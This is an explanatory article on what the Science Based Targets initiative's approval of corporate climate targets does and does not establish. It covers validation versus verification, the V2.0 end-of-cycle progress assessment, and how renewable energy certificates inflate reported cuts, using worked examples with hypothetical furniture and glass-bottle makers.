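# Approving Corporate Climate Targets Without Verifying That They Are Met

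## What does approving a corporate climate target establish?

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a British charity that writes standards for corporate climate targets. It began in 2015, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*, and its partners include the United Nations Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the World Wide Fund for Nature. A company that plans to cut its greenhouse gas emissions can submit its target to SBTi Services, whose reviewers check it against the standards for a fee and approve it if it conforms. This check is usually called target validation. The charity wholly owns SBTi Services, though SBTi's *Validation services* describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently.

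The scheme has grown quickly, from about 4,200 companies with validated targets in 2023 to 9,764 at the end of 2025 by the SBTi's (2026) count. SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026) put the number at more than 11,600 in August 2026, and the public register, SBTi's *Target dashboard*, showed 12,162 that autumn. Of the companies on the register, 2,846 had net-zero targets, which run to 2050 at the latest, and 2,320 had an active "commitment", which is only a public promise to submit a target later. When the number of validated companies passed 10,000 in January 2026, the SBTi (2026) put their share of global market capitalization at more than 40%. The number of companies is a rougher guide to scale, because it includes small firms and financial institutions and counts a firm of twenty people the same as Danone.

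### What a near-term target consists of

Most companies start with a near-term target, which names a base year, a target year, the emissions it covers and a percentage cut. For example, a furniture maker might apply in early 2024 with a target to reduce its scope 1 and 2 emissions 46.2% by 2030 from a 2019 base year.

The base year is the year against which the company measures the cut. Under the rules in SBTi's *FAQs* it can be no earlier than 2015, and it should be typical of the business, so a year that a merger or a pandemic distorted will not do. The target year must fall five to ten years after submission. For an application in the first half of 2024, that meant any year from 2028 to 2033. (A new standard of June 2026, the Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0, works with five-year targets instead, as SBTi's *Key Terms* sets out.)

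"Scopes" are the accounting categories for a company's emissions. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, from its own boilers, vehicles and factories. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, which for a sofa maker range from felling the timber to disposing of the old sofa. For many companies, Scope 3 is by far the largest category.

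The criteria that the SBTi (2024) issued in March 2024 set the share of emissions that a company's targets must cover. A target for scopes 1 and 2 is required and must cover at least 95% of their combined emissions. If scope 3 makes up 40% or more of the company's total emissions, the company also needs a target covering at least 67% of its scope 3 emissions. Suppose the furniture maker emitted 100,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 in 2019, and 900,000 tonnes in scope 3. Its targets must cover 95,000 tonnes of the first amount and 603,000 tonnes of the second, so they can meet the criteria while leaving out 302,000 tonnes, about 30% of its emissions. Small firms do not need a near-term scope 3 target, only a commitment to measure and reduce those emissions.

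A company cannot count carbon credits as progress toward its target. Each credit is a certificate for a tonne of emissions that somebody else avoided, reduced or removed.

### What the validator compares

The main step in the check is to compare the percentage cut that the company proposes with the smallest percentage cut that the SBTi accepts. The SBTi derives this minimum from a warming pathway, a scenario of how fast emissions would have to fall to stop global warming at a given temperature. Validators have worked this way for years, and the SBTi's *Target Validation Protocol* (2019) already listed the minimum values and referred readers to a separate paper for their derivation.

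About four in five companies with approved targets use the simplest method, the "absolute contraction approach". Every company cuts its total emissions by at least the same yearly rate, whatever its size. A guide that Microsoft wrote for its suppliers gives the rate for scopes 1 and 2 as 4.2% a year, which corresponds to warming of 1.5°C. Each year's 4.2% is a share of base-year emissions, so the sum for the furniture maker is short:

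minimum cut = 4.2% × (2030 − 2019) = 46.2%

The company's target just passes. Meeting it would limit the company's scope 1 and 2 emissions to 53,800 tonnes in 2030. If the company had proposed a 40% cut, SBTi Services would have rejected the target with feedback, and the company could have revised and resubmitted it. The main alternative method, the "sectoral decarbonization approach", replaces the common rate with a pathway for a single industry. The company must also report its emissions for a recent year so that the reviewer can judge the target's ambition from that year as well as from the base year. This makes it harder to get approval for a cut that has mostly happened already.

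The rules for Scope 3 are looser. A company may follow a slower pathway that holds warming "well below 2°C", aim to have its suppliers set their own targets, or promise to cut emissions per unit of product. According to the version history in the 2024 criteria, the minimum for this last kind of target is a 7% cut a year, compounded, and absolute emissions can still rise. At that rate, the furniture maker would roughly halve its emissions per chair over ten years, but if it sold more than about twice as many chairs, its total emissions would rise even though it had met its target.

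The remaining criteria deal with the target's boundary, the method and accounting behind it, its timeframe, special rules for some sectors, and reporting. None of their headings covers whether the company has a plan, a budget or the technology to make the cut. The reviewer works from the company's submission form and the company's own greenhouse gas inventory. In *A beginner's guide to target validation*, Cochrane (2026) reported for SBTi Services that the whole process took 47 days on average by January 2026. SBTi Services was then moving to a 30-day schedule. An approved company gets a place on the public dashboard and may use the SBTi's logo alongside its target.

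### Validation, verification and assurance

In the standards that govern this kind of checking, "validation" has a settled meaning that is narrower than its everyday one. *Conformity assessment* (2019), standard ISO/IEC 17029 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out general requirements for checking bodies and distinguishes validation from verification. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use or a projected outcome, and amounts to "confirmation of plausibility". Verification applies to claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and amounts to "confirmation of truthfulness".

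ISO 14064-3, the standard for greenhouse gas statements, makes the same distinction in more practical terms (ISO, 2019). A verifier evaluates a statement of historical data to determine whether it is "materially correct", meaning free of errors big enough to change the decisions of the people relying on it. A validator evaluates "the reasonableness of the assumptions, limitations and methods" behind a statement about future activities. The previous edition, from 2006, treated the two procedures in parallel, but the new one takes them one after the other because, according to its foreword, the processes are "significantly different".

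The SBTi describes its role as validation. Cochrane writes that SBTi Services validates targets, while verification is optional and is done by independent third parties before a company submits its target. A company's base-year emissions may therefore be unverified, as well as its future emissions. The SBTi wants base-year data to be accurate and verifiable, but data can be verifiable without anyone having checked them. If the furniture maker really emitted 90,000 tonnes in 2019, and not the 100,000 it reported, reaching 53,800 tonnes would be a cut of about 40%, which is below the minimum, but the approval would be based on the reported figure.

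An approved target is "plausible" in the sense that it fits a pathway to net-zero emissions by 2050. Cochrane describes an assessment of whether the submitted target meets the requirements of the SBTi's standards. The reviewer does not estimate how likely the company is to achieve the target. Under ISO 14064-3, a validator can assess how likely the planned activities are to produce the stated result, if the parties include that in the scope of the work.

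The third term, assurance, refers to the confidence that a check provides. ISO defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of confidence, and limited assurance as a reduced level. The two levels differ in the kind and amount of evidence verifiers gather. Verifiers can recalculate totals, take samples, test a company's internal controls, or trace a reported figure back to the underlying meter readings and fuel bills. For limited assurance, they plan lighter checks. The verifier and client agree on the level before the work starts, and the verifier cannot change it partway through.

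SBTi Services calls its validation a "limited-assurance decision process", which means that a reviewer has compared a target with criteria. An investor who knows the term "limited assurance" from audited emissions reports might mistakenly think that somebody has tested the company's data. ISO/IEC 17029 allows the term "assurance" for both validation and verification, but the definition of limited assurance in SBTi's *Key Terms* comes from ISO 14064-3, which applies assurance only to historical information.

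According to ISO, a validation statement reflects only the situation when it is issued. ISO's later guidelines for validation and verification programmes, also titled *Conformity assessment*, describe such a statement as normally a one-off, with no period of validity. A second validation some years later is a separate assessment and does not count as surveillance of the first.

### Strict enough, and met?

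A climate target is adequate if it is strict enough for its purpose. Whether the company does what it promised is a separate question of adherence, or, for a climate target, delivery. A company can meet or miss a target whether or not the target is adequate. The table shows the furniture maker's scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2030, starting from 100,000 tonnes, under the approved target and under a much weaker one that the SBTi would have refused. The outcomes are invented, except for the 53,800-tonne limit.

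| | Target met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate target** (46.2% cut) | 53,800 tonnes or less | 85,000 tonnes, a 15% cut |
| **Inadequate target** (20% cut) | 80,000 tonnes | 95,000 tonnes, a 5% cut |

Approval places a company in the top row, but it doesn't show which column the company will end up in, because the reviewer made the decision in 2024, before the 2030 emissions occurred. Emissions can differ more between the columns than between the rows. Here, the company that met a weak target emits 5,000 tonnes less than the one that missed a strong target. The order would reverse if the miss were small, since a company that narrowly misses a 46.2% target still cuts its emissions by more than one that exactly meets a 20% target. A company with a weak target, or none, can also make deep cuts for its own reasons.

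Companies with approved targets may still tend to cut emissions more than others, perhaps because the firms that apply already intend to act, or because a public target puts pressure on managers. Researchers would have to establish this from emissions data collected after approval, and the evidence so far is mixed. The validator's decision includes no such data, so a reader who treats the logo as evidence of falling emissions is relying on a correlation that SBTi Services did not examine.

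Approval establishes only that a target was adequate by the SBTi's own criteria at the time. In July 2022, the SBTi raised the minimum for most companies' scope 1 and 2 targets to the 1.5°C pathway. Earlier targets in line with 2°C or "well below 2°C" stayed valid, and a company has to raise such a target to the newer minimum only when its five-year review against the current criteria is due. A 2025 revision of the criteria did not change the level of ambition, according to SBTi's *What's new* (2025).

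## What does the Science Based Targets initiative check after approval?

Under the rules that approved companies still follow, the SBTi checks very little after approval. A company has to publish its emissions and progress every year, recalculate its target if a merger or similar change makes the old one invalid, and review the target after five years. None of this requires the SBTi to find out whether emissions have fallen. According to the SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the reasoning behind V2.0, the old model had no standardized way to assess a company's progress. V2.0 adds an assessment at the end of each target, but the company supplies the figures, and the SBTi has left it to a later document to define how much progress is enough.

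### Annual reports and the five-year review

The current rules are the Corporate Net-Zero Standard V1.3.1 and the Near-Term Criteria V5.3. The annual report is the only one of the three duties that concerns results, and the company writes it without outside help or supervision. The SBTi explained in its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Public Consultation* that earlier versions of the standard required companies to report emissions and target progress each year but did not specify the data points. The furniture maker could therefore publish one total for the whole company and add that it was on track for 2030. A more forthcoming competitor might publish each scope separately, next to the base-year figure and the percentage cut so far. Both companies would have met the reporting requirement without a review by an outside practitioner, but a reader could work out only the competitor's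 progress.

The SBTi is more directly involved in the five-year review, which it introduced in 2019, but the review tests the target, not the company's results. It checks whether the target still meets current criteria, for example on temperature alignment. If it doesn't, the company has to submit a stricter one. In its July 2025 guidance on the process, the SBTi (2025) told companies, "This is not a review of progress made".

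The SBTi's *Forging the Next Chapter* gives the example of a company whose target, approved in March 2021, runs from a 2020 base year to 2028. Its review starts at the end of March 2026. The company then has six months to submit the results, with evidence for each criterion, and a year to submit revised targets if it needs them. By then more than half of the target period has passed, and the company should have several years of emissions data that would show whether it is on course, but the outcome of the review does not depend on its progress.

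The SBTi relaxed its five-year review procedure in the summer of 2026. A company that already knows it needs a new target can skip the review form, and its public status no longer changes halfway through the year. Companies that want to move to the new standard, V2.0, can also apply to postpone the update until that standard is in operation, according to the SBTi's *What companies need to know about updates to the Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026). The SBTi decides case by case and expects applicants to show that they are ready for the move. Few companies have reached this stage, because most approvals are less than five years old. In August 2026 the SBTi counted just over 300 whose reviews fell due by the end of the year.

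These rules set no consequence for missing a target. The public dashboard labels a company "Commitment Removed" when its promise to submit a target no longer stands. In 2025 the SBTi announced more detailed labels, which mark commitments and targets as active, extended, updated, expired, inactive, withdrawn or archived. None of these labels shows whether a company met its target. The dashboard can show that a commitment or target lapsed, but not that the company's emissions rose. The old model also did not formally require a company to set another target when one ended, although the five-year review often had a similar effect.

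In 2024, the SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* listed planned research on target achievement, starting with scopes 1 and 2, among the projects that would feed into V2.0 of the standard. The timeline in the Basis for Conclusions names five research outputs from the drafting period, which cover scope 3, carbon credits and other certificates but not target achievement.

### What V2.0 requires of a company

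The SBTi published V2.0 on 11 June 2026, after two public consultations and a trial with 52 companies. The SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) lists an assessment at the end of each target as a new requirement. V2.0 also drops the five-year review for companies on the new standard, since every near-term target now lasts five years and the company must then submit a new one.

The scrutiny a company faces depends on its size and on where its ultimate parent is incorporated. A company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees belongs to Category A anywhere in the world. If its ultimate parent is incorporated in a high-income country, a company also belongs to Category A if it emits at least 10,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2, or if it reaches two of three lower thresholds: a balance sheet of €25 million, a turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. All other companies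 belong to Category B. The furniture maker, with its 100,000 tonnes, would be in Category A if its parent were German. With the same emissions, it would be in Category B if its parent were in a middle-income country and the group had 900 employees and a turnover of €400 million.

For a Category A company, the extra scrutiny begins before approval, when an independent practitioner must give at least limited assurance on its base-year data. The old rules did not require this. If the furniture maker had reported 100,000 tonnes when it emitted 90,000, limited assurance might or might not have caught the error. Every company also needs a transition plan, which lists the actions it will take to reach its targets. The SBTi confirms that the plan exists and contains the required elements, according to its *Executive Summary* (2026), but leaves readers to judge whether the plan would work. A Category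 A company has up to 15 months after approval to publish its plan.

After approval, the annual report comes first. The criteria that the SBTi (2026) published alongside the full standard finally specify its contents, under criterion C36. The company has to report:

- progress on each target separately, even if it advertises a single combined figure
- its scope 1 and scope 2 emissions
- the actions it has taken, and any material barriers to progress
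- whether a third party has assured the data.

The SBTi recommends, but does not require, a full scope 3 inventory in these yearly reports. The furniture maker must still report progress against its scope 3 target, but for most of the cycle it does not have to publish a complete account of its scope 3 emissions, which make up 90% of its footprint. The validation body considers C36 at the End-of-cycle Assessment, so a company that stopped reporting in its second year might not hear from the SBTi about it until after the fifth.

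At the end of the five years, the company assesses its own progress under criterion C37. It compiles an emissions inventory covering all three scopes for the target year, calculates the change since the base year, and uses the SBTi's methods to calculate the result for each target. If it has bought certificates or paid for projects whose effects don't appear in its own inventory, it reports them separately. It also has to explain what limited its progress and how it is responding. A Category A company then obtains at least limited assurance on the data and calculations, which the SBTi only recommends for Category B companies.

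The company submits the result for the End-of-cycle Assessment. An "SBTi-recognized validation body", a term that could include organizations other than SBTi Services, compares the submission with the criteria and must finish within 12 months of the end of the target period. The body does not recalculate the inventory, and no one from the SBTi visits a factory or asks to see a fuel bill. The SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026) states that neither the SBTi nor any "SBTi-recognized validation body independently verifies" what companies submit. The company and any assurance provider it hires remain responsible for accuracy.

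One outside practitioner, whom the company chose and paid, is therefore the only outsider who might catch a false figure from a Category A company, and no outsider checks a Category B company's figures. The practitioner's opinion is still useful because it covers the figures that determine whether the company met its target, and the old rules did not require one. But the SBTi relies on the practitioner's work without repeating it.

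A company can also pass these two criteria after missing its target, because C36 and C37 require it to measure, calculate, report and explain, but not to have cut emissions by the promised amount. If the furniture maker promised a 20% cut and achieved 4%, it would still meet both criteria by reporting the 4% correctly, with the right assurance and a list of barriers.

The public can see more than before. The company must publish its results in its next round of reporting after the assessment and let the SBTi display "relevant information" on the dashboard within six months. How useful the display is will depend on what the SBTi counts as relevant. Investors could quickly compare companies if it showed a percentage next to each target, but they would learn very little from a label that only marked the assessment as complete.

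### Best efforts and the minimum progress criteria

The SBTi does not treat a missed target as a breach in itself. Under V2.0, companies pursue their targets on what the SBTi's *Reporting & Assessing Target Progress* (2026) calls a best-efforts basis. A company must take all relevant actions within its control or influence, and manage the risks and outside conditions its plan depends on. A company that misses a target may set new ones if it can show that it used the means available and took credible action to overcome the barriers.

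Suppose the furniture maker planned to replace its gas-fired drying kilns with electric ones in 2029, but the local grid operator could not provide a large enough connection until 2033. The company applied early, insulated the old kilns in the meantime and published the reason for the delay. It would miss the target and probably stay in the scheme. If it kept the gas kilns because it preferred to spend the money on a showroom, it should fail the test. Many real cases would lie between these two, for instance when electric kilns were available but would have cost a year's profit. The validation body would then have to decide whether the high cost was a barrier or an excuse, based on documents the company had written.

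Judging companies on effort is reasonable because they do not control electricity grids or their suppliers' factories. A rule that expelled every company that fell short would punish ambitious companies that had bad luck along with those that never tried. But effort is harder to check than emissions. Invoices record how much gas a company buys, whereas deciding whether it used every available means requires a judgement about what else it could have done. The SBTi says it will hold companies to their best efforts through commercial incentives, regular scrutiny of published progress with periodic assurance, and minimum progress criteria.

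The End-of-cycle Assessment has no pass mark. Only the minimum progress criteria could set one, and they do not exist yet. The SBTi intends to put them in an Assurance Manual and apply them to companies that want new targets after their first cycle under V2.0. In late October 2026, the online text of the standard still listed the criteria as forthcoming. The SBTi has said it will publish further assurance documents before the standard takes effect in early 2027.

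Until then, it is unclear how the criteria will fit with best efforts. If the Manual sets a numerical floor, such as half of the promised cut, a company could use every means it had and still be refused. If the Manual only asks for evidence of effort, a company may pass however much it emits. The SBTi's rules for an optional programme that recognises companies for taking responsibility for their remaining emissions are some indication of its thinking. The November 2025 draft would have required companies with an earlier assessment to deliver 90% of what they had promised on all their targets before joining. The final version asks for "substantial progress", meaning progress consistent with the expected trajectory, along with credible action. The SBTi dropped the number because a single benchmark was hard to apply across so many kinds of target, and the Manual's writers will face the same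 difficulty.

If the SBTi sanctions a company, it does so by refusing to validate the company's next set of targets. Companies are expected to resolve any material nonconformity found in an earlier assessment before they can get a new approval. The SBTi's description of its assurance model includes no fine, no public notice of failure, and no provision for withdrawing approval from a company that is falling behind partway through a cycle. Later documents could add such measures.

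The timing of renewals may weaken even this sanction. A company can submit its next targets up to 24 months before the current ones end, and the SBTi strongly encourages early submission to avoid a gap between targets. If the furniture maker's first V2.0 target ran to the end of 2031, it could apply for its second in January 2030, before anyone had assessed the first. The End-of-cycle Assessment might come as late as December 2032, when the company would already have held an approved second target for a year or more. Unless the Manual provides for early renewals, the SBTi could not use that assessment to refuse an application until the company applied for its third target, in 2035 or later.

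A company that stays in the scheme after a miss faces a steeper path, and the SBTi presents this as part of how the system corrects itself. The effect is real, though it is smaller than it sounds. Suppose that the furniture maker emits 60,000 tonnes in scope 1 in 2026 and uses the simplest method, a straight line down to net zero in 2050. If the small residual emissions that V2.0 allows at net zero are ignored, the line falls by the same amount every year:

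yearly cut = 60,000 ÷ 24 = 2,500 tonnes

The target for 2031 is then 47,500 tonnes. A company that meets it and draws a new line from there to 2050 continues at 2,500 tonnes a year and reaches 35,000 tonnes in 2036. Now suppose that the company makes no cuts at all in the first cycle, and its new base year is 2031:

new yearly cut = 60,000 ÷ 19 ≈ 3,158 tonnes

Its target for 2036 is about 44,200 tonnes. It has to cut more tonnes per year than the company that kept its promise, but both companies' second targets are a 26.3% cut from the new base year. Over the first five years it emitted 37,500 tonnes more than planned, and its new target doesn't require it to make up for that excess. The SBTi recommends that companies buy carbon removals when they miss a target, but it doesn't require this, and the removals don't count as progress.

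### How the progress test changed during drafting

The first public draft, which the SBTi (2025) released in March 2025, closely linked the approval of new targets to the assessment of old ones. Within 12 months of the end of a target, a company would calculate its progress using the draft's formulas. It would then apply for "renewal validation", which required it to show that it had conformed with the standard throughout the previous cycle. The SBTi said this was meant to prevent companies from failing to conform cycle after cycle. The draft did not set a pass mark for emissions either, and the SBTi expected companies' progress to vary, but a company had to submit its results to get its renewal.

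That draft also contained stronger remedies for a shortfall in scope 1. One proposal would have made companies cover the gap with permanent carbon removals. A separate target-setting method, budget-conserving contraction, took account of a company's past emissions to keep its total emissions over time within a fixed limit. In the example above, such a method could have required the furniture maker to make up for the extra 37,500 tonnes with deeper cuts later. *Consultation on the Draft Standard*, a client summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, also mentions spot checks that might take place at any time.

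The SBTi dropped most of this in stages. In the first consultation, 47% of respondents preferred the straight line and 31% preferred the budget method, which many considered too complex and thought needed too much historical data. Few supported using it to correct for overshoot. The SBTi's own analysis found that the two methods differed much less once companies had to use a recent base year, and the SBTi kept the idea of a carbon budget only within an option for companies with long-lived plant. Few respondents supported compulsory removals, and most preferred to close gaps with stronger targets in the next cycle. Civil society groups opposed removals because, they argued, allowing them could weaken the incentive to cut emissions within the value chain.

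The November 2025 draft, described in the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2 Second Public Consultation*, kept the assessment at renewal and made spot checks optional. It also told companies to make best efforts to meet their targets and to be open about any deviation, its causes and the planned corrections. Respondents to this consultation stressed that companies should not have to wait for the results of one cycle before securing targets for the next, so the SBTi separated the assessment from the renewal. This prevented gaps between targets, but it also meant a company could renew before anyone had assessed its first target.

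In the final text, the SBTi also changed the name of the drafts' "Performance Assessment" to "End-of-cycle Assessment" and replaced "performance" with "progress" throughout the standard. The Basis for Conclusions gives two reasons. Some actions that V2.0 recognizes, such as buying certificates for low-carbon materials, may not show up fully in a company's own inventory, so a simple verdict on performance would fit them badly. The word "performance" can also imply a definitive judgement on achievement, and the SBTi wanted "to avoid overstating the role" of the validation body, since the company assesses itself. This advice came from an internal quality review, outside lawyers and the SBTi's Technical Council, which approves its standards. The final description of the assurance model does not mention spot checks.

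The new name is more accurate than the old one, because the March 2025 draft also left the calculation to the company. Separating renewal from assessment and postponing the minimum progress criteria probably matter more, since both changes affect what happens to a company that has done badly.

Some requirements became firmer over the same period. In March 2025 the SBTi was still asking whether third-party assurance of progress data should be compulsory or merely recommended. The final text makes it compulsory for Category A companies, despite complaints about the cost and the shortage of qualified auditors. The SBTi also kept the duty to disclose barriers despite some caution from industry, partly because outside lawyers warned of greenwashing if companies could repeatedly fall short without clearly saying so. It adopted both requirements even though about three quarters of the responses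 in each consultation came from industry and around a tenth or less from civil society.

### When the first assessments fall due

Validation under V2.0 begins in the first quarter of 2027. Companies can still submit targets under the old rules until 31 January 2028 according to the Main Changes Document, or until the end of 2027 according to the Executive Summary. A company can undergo an End-of-cycle Assessment only after the period covered by its V2.0 target ends, so the first results are years away.

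The exact year depends on the base year, which under V2.0 is the most recent year with comprehensive data. For a company applying in early 2027, that will often be 2025 and sometimes 2026. In the examples in the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard (CNZS) V2 Public Consultation #2* (2025), the five years run from the base year. The table follows that method and assumes that companies report by calendar year.

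| Company's route into V2.0 | First V2.0 target ends | Assessment complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in early 2027, base year 2025 | 2030 | End of 2031 |
| Approved in early 2027, base year 2026 | 2031 | End of 2032 |
| Old target to 2030, then a V2.0 target for 2030–2035 | 2035 | End of 2036 |
| Approved under the old rules in early 2028, moves to V2.0 at its five-year review in 2033 | About 2038 | About 2039 |

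The earliest deadline is therefore the end of 2031, and the results might not appear on the dashboard until the middle of 2032. If the five years run from approval instead, the first deadlines move to 2032 or 2033. Deadlines could come sooner, because the November 2025 draft allowed a shorter first target for companies wanting to match it to their business cycle. The last row is based on the SBTi's plan from the same month, which keeps old targets valid until their next five-year review, an update or their own end date, whichever comes first.

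The third row applies to companies like the furniture maker, which already have targets for 2030. The SBTi advises them to start setting targets for 2030–2035 under V2.0 from 2028. It says they will be able to use the new progress assessment for their existing targets, but it does not appear to require this. The minimum progress criteria will not cover these targets because they apply only after a first cycle under V2.0. When the 2030 targets end, the SBTi may have no assessment of its own of how many companies met them, and anyone who wants to know would have to work it out from what the companies publish.

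## How can one tell whether a company has met its target?

A company has met its target if its emissions in the target year are no higher than the promised level. That comparison is simple, but the emissions are hard to establish, because two accepted ways of counting can put the same company's cut at 10% or at 42%.

A hypothetical maker of glass bottles emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020. Of these, 60,000 were scope 1, mostly from gas-fired furnaces, and 40,000 were scope 2, from the electricity it bought. It promised to cut the total by 42% by 2030, to 58,000 tonnes. This is the SBTi's minimum cut of 4.2% a year. The pandemic barely affected the company's output, so 2020 is an acceptable base year.

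### Progress before the target year

The usual way to measure progress partway through is to divide the cut achieved by the cut promised, and to compare the result with the share of the time that has passed. Suppose the bottle maker emits 85,000 tonnes in 2025:

progress = (100,000 − 85,000) ÷ (100,000 − 58,000) = 15,000 ÷ 42,000 ≈ 36%

time elapsed = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%

The company is behind schedule, having made 36% of its planned cut in 50% of the time. To be on schedule, its emissions would need to be down to 79,000 tonnes by now. It has cut 3,000 tonnes a year so far and now needs to cut 5,400 tonnes a year to meet its target.

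This comparison assumes that emissions should fall in a straight line, but factories tend to cut emissions in steps. If the bottle maker plans to replace its largest gas furnace with an electric one in 2028, it will look behind schedule until then but may still finish on time. Another company might look ahead because it has made the cheap changes, yet have no plan for the expensive ones. The ratio is therefore more informative alongside a dated list of investments. In V2.0, the SBTi makes some allowance for stepwise cuts by letting a company base a scope 1 target on its own schedule for converting or retiring plant, if the schedule is consistent with net zero by 2050.

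Emissions before the target year also affect the climate. If the bottle maker cut its emissions by the same amount each year, it would emit 769,000 tonnes from 2021 to 2030. If it did nothing until the last year and then dropped to 58,000, it would emit 958,000 tonnes and still meet its target. A single year's emissions can also be unrepresentative. A company that normally emits 85,000 tonnes a year would come in below 58,000 if a strike closed its plants for four months of 2030.

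### Two ways to count the same electricity

Suppose that by 2030 the bottle maker has cut its scope 1 emissions to 54,000 tonnes. In 2020 it bought 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emitted 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. In 2030 it buys 120,000 megawatt-hours, but the grid emits only 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the company's scope 2 emissions are 36,000 tonnes. Its total is 90,000 tonnes, a 10% cut, which misses the target by a wide margin.

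That calculation is called "location-based" because it uses the average emissions of the local grid. The alternative, "market-based" accounting, uses the emissions of the generation the company has chosen to pay for. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a nonprofit whose accounting rules the SBTi builds on, requires companies to report both figures, as SBTi's *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022) explains. Before V2.0, a company could base its SBTi target on either one.

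Companies often make this choice by buying renewable energy certificates. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it adds to the grid and can sell the certificate separately from the power. Each certificate lets the buyer count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as free of emissions. If the bottle maker buys 108,000 certificates to cover 90% of its electricity and counts the other 10% at the grid average, its scope 2 emissions fall to 3,600 tonnes.

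| | 2020 | 2030, location-based | 2030, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 (tonnes) | 60,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Scope 2 (tonnes) | 40,000 | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| Total (tonnes) | 100,000 | 90,000 | 57,600 |
| Cut since 2020 | – | 10% | 42.4% |
| Share of promised cut | – | 24% | 101% |

The company meets its target with 400 tonnes to spare on the market-based figure, although its furnaces and power consumption are the same in both columns. Because the target combines scopes 1 and 2, the certificates also make up for the furnaces, whose emissions have fallen by only a tenth.

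Neither figure measures only what the company itself has done. The location-based figure fell because the grid became cleaner, even though the company used 20% more electricity. The market-based figure fell because the company bought certificates. Whether that reduced anyone's emissions depends on whether the purchase led to renewable generation that would not otherwise have existed, a condition called "additionality".

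### How much certificates changed reported results

The best-known evidence is a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues, who examined the emissions reports of 115 companies with approved science-based targets. From 2015 to 2019, the companies reported a combined 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy, well above the roughly 17% that the SBTi's 4.2% a year would produce over four years. But 89% of the companies used renewable energy certificates to claim reductions, and two-thirds of the combined cut came from certificates that probably added no renewable generation. The researchers estimated the real cut at about 10%. Most of that came from cleaner grids, and the companies' growing electricity use cancelled part of the gain.

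The estimate depends on which certificates the researchers treated as effective. They accepted those that came with a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy electricity and certificates from a named generator for ten years or more, because a guaranteed income can help a developer finance a new wind or solar farm. They treated the rest as ineffective because earlier research had found that certificate prices were generally too low and uncertain to influence investment. For example, a company on a coal-heavy European grid could buy cheap certificates from an old Norwegian hydropower plant that would have run anyway. If some of the rejected certificates did lead to new generation, the real cut was larger than 10%, but many of them would have had to do so for it to come close to 31%.

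The researchers also estimated that 42% of the scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real unless the accounting changed, according to Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits*. The University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) reported that Matthew Brander, one of the researchers, proposed either excluding certificates or accepting only arrangements that lead to new electricity generation. The SBTi replied within days that it shared the concern about "low-impact instruments" and would work on it with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

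These figures describe companies' purchases before 2020. A later paper, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), followed 206 companies from their base years, typically 2019, to 2022, a period in which they more than doubled their purchases of certificates. The researchers recalculated the companies' results under three proposed requirements for certificates: that they come from nearby generators, from newer generators, and through power purchase agreements. With all three in place, the companies' combined cut in scope 2 emissions fell only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. A few companies did better under the requirements because they had replaced weak certificates with stronger ones over time.

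### What V2.0 changes

Under V2.0, a company must set separate targets for scopes 1 and 2, and any emissions target for scope 2 must be based on location-based emissions. If the bottle maker had promised a 42% cut in each scope, its scope 1 limit would have been 34,800 tonnes. Its furnaces still emitted 54,000 tonnes, so it would have missed that target however many electricity certificates it bought.

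A company may still use qualifying certificates as evidence of progress, because SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) separates that evidence from the basis for setting a target. Only a claim to have reduced emissions must rest on the physical inventory, which uses the location-based figure. The bottle maker could therefore claim a 10% cut in scope 2, report its 108,000 certificates separately, and present both as progress toward its target. The SBTi has not yet decided how to combine the two into one verdict. Its *From Ambition to Action* (2026) calls this the "remaining area of development" and promised draft guidance for the last quarter of 2026. A company can also promise to raise its share of low-carbon electricity instead of setting a scope 2 emissions target, unless it is a Category A company whose consumption will grow by more than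 20% a year.

The certificates must now meet stricter conditions. The power must come from a region that could plausibly supply the buyer, from a generator that began operating or was re-powered in the past 15 years, and be generated within 12 months of the buyer's consumption, with some exceptions. The old Norwegian hydropower plant would normally fail the age condition. These conditions resemble two of the three restrictions that Bjørn, Lund and Brander tested, but V2.0 does not adopt the third, which would require companies to buy certificates through long-term contracts. Certificates from a subsidized wind farm built in 2022 would pass even if the farm would have operated without the buyer's money.

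Matching over a year also lets the bottle maker cover the electricity it buys on a winter night with certificates from a solar farm in July. The SBTi's second draft would have phased in hourly matching for large users, but the final text only requires Category A companies to report the hourly figure in any region where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year. Hans and Mooldijk (2026) called this a missed opportunity in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, an analysis for the NewClimate Institute. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol may go further. Its draft would allow credit only for clean power generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the electricity a company uses, Fortune (2026) reported. The Protocol expects to publish the new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

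V2.0 also accepts certificates for some fuels and materials in scopes 1 and 3, whereas the older SBTi rules allowed market-based accounting only for scope 2. Additionality will then become a question for steel and biogas, as it has been for electricity.

### Sold plants and growing output

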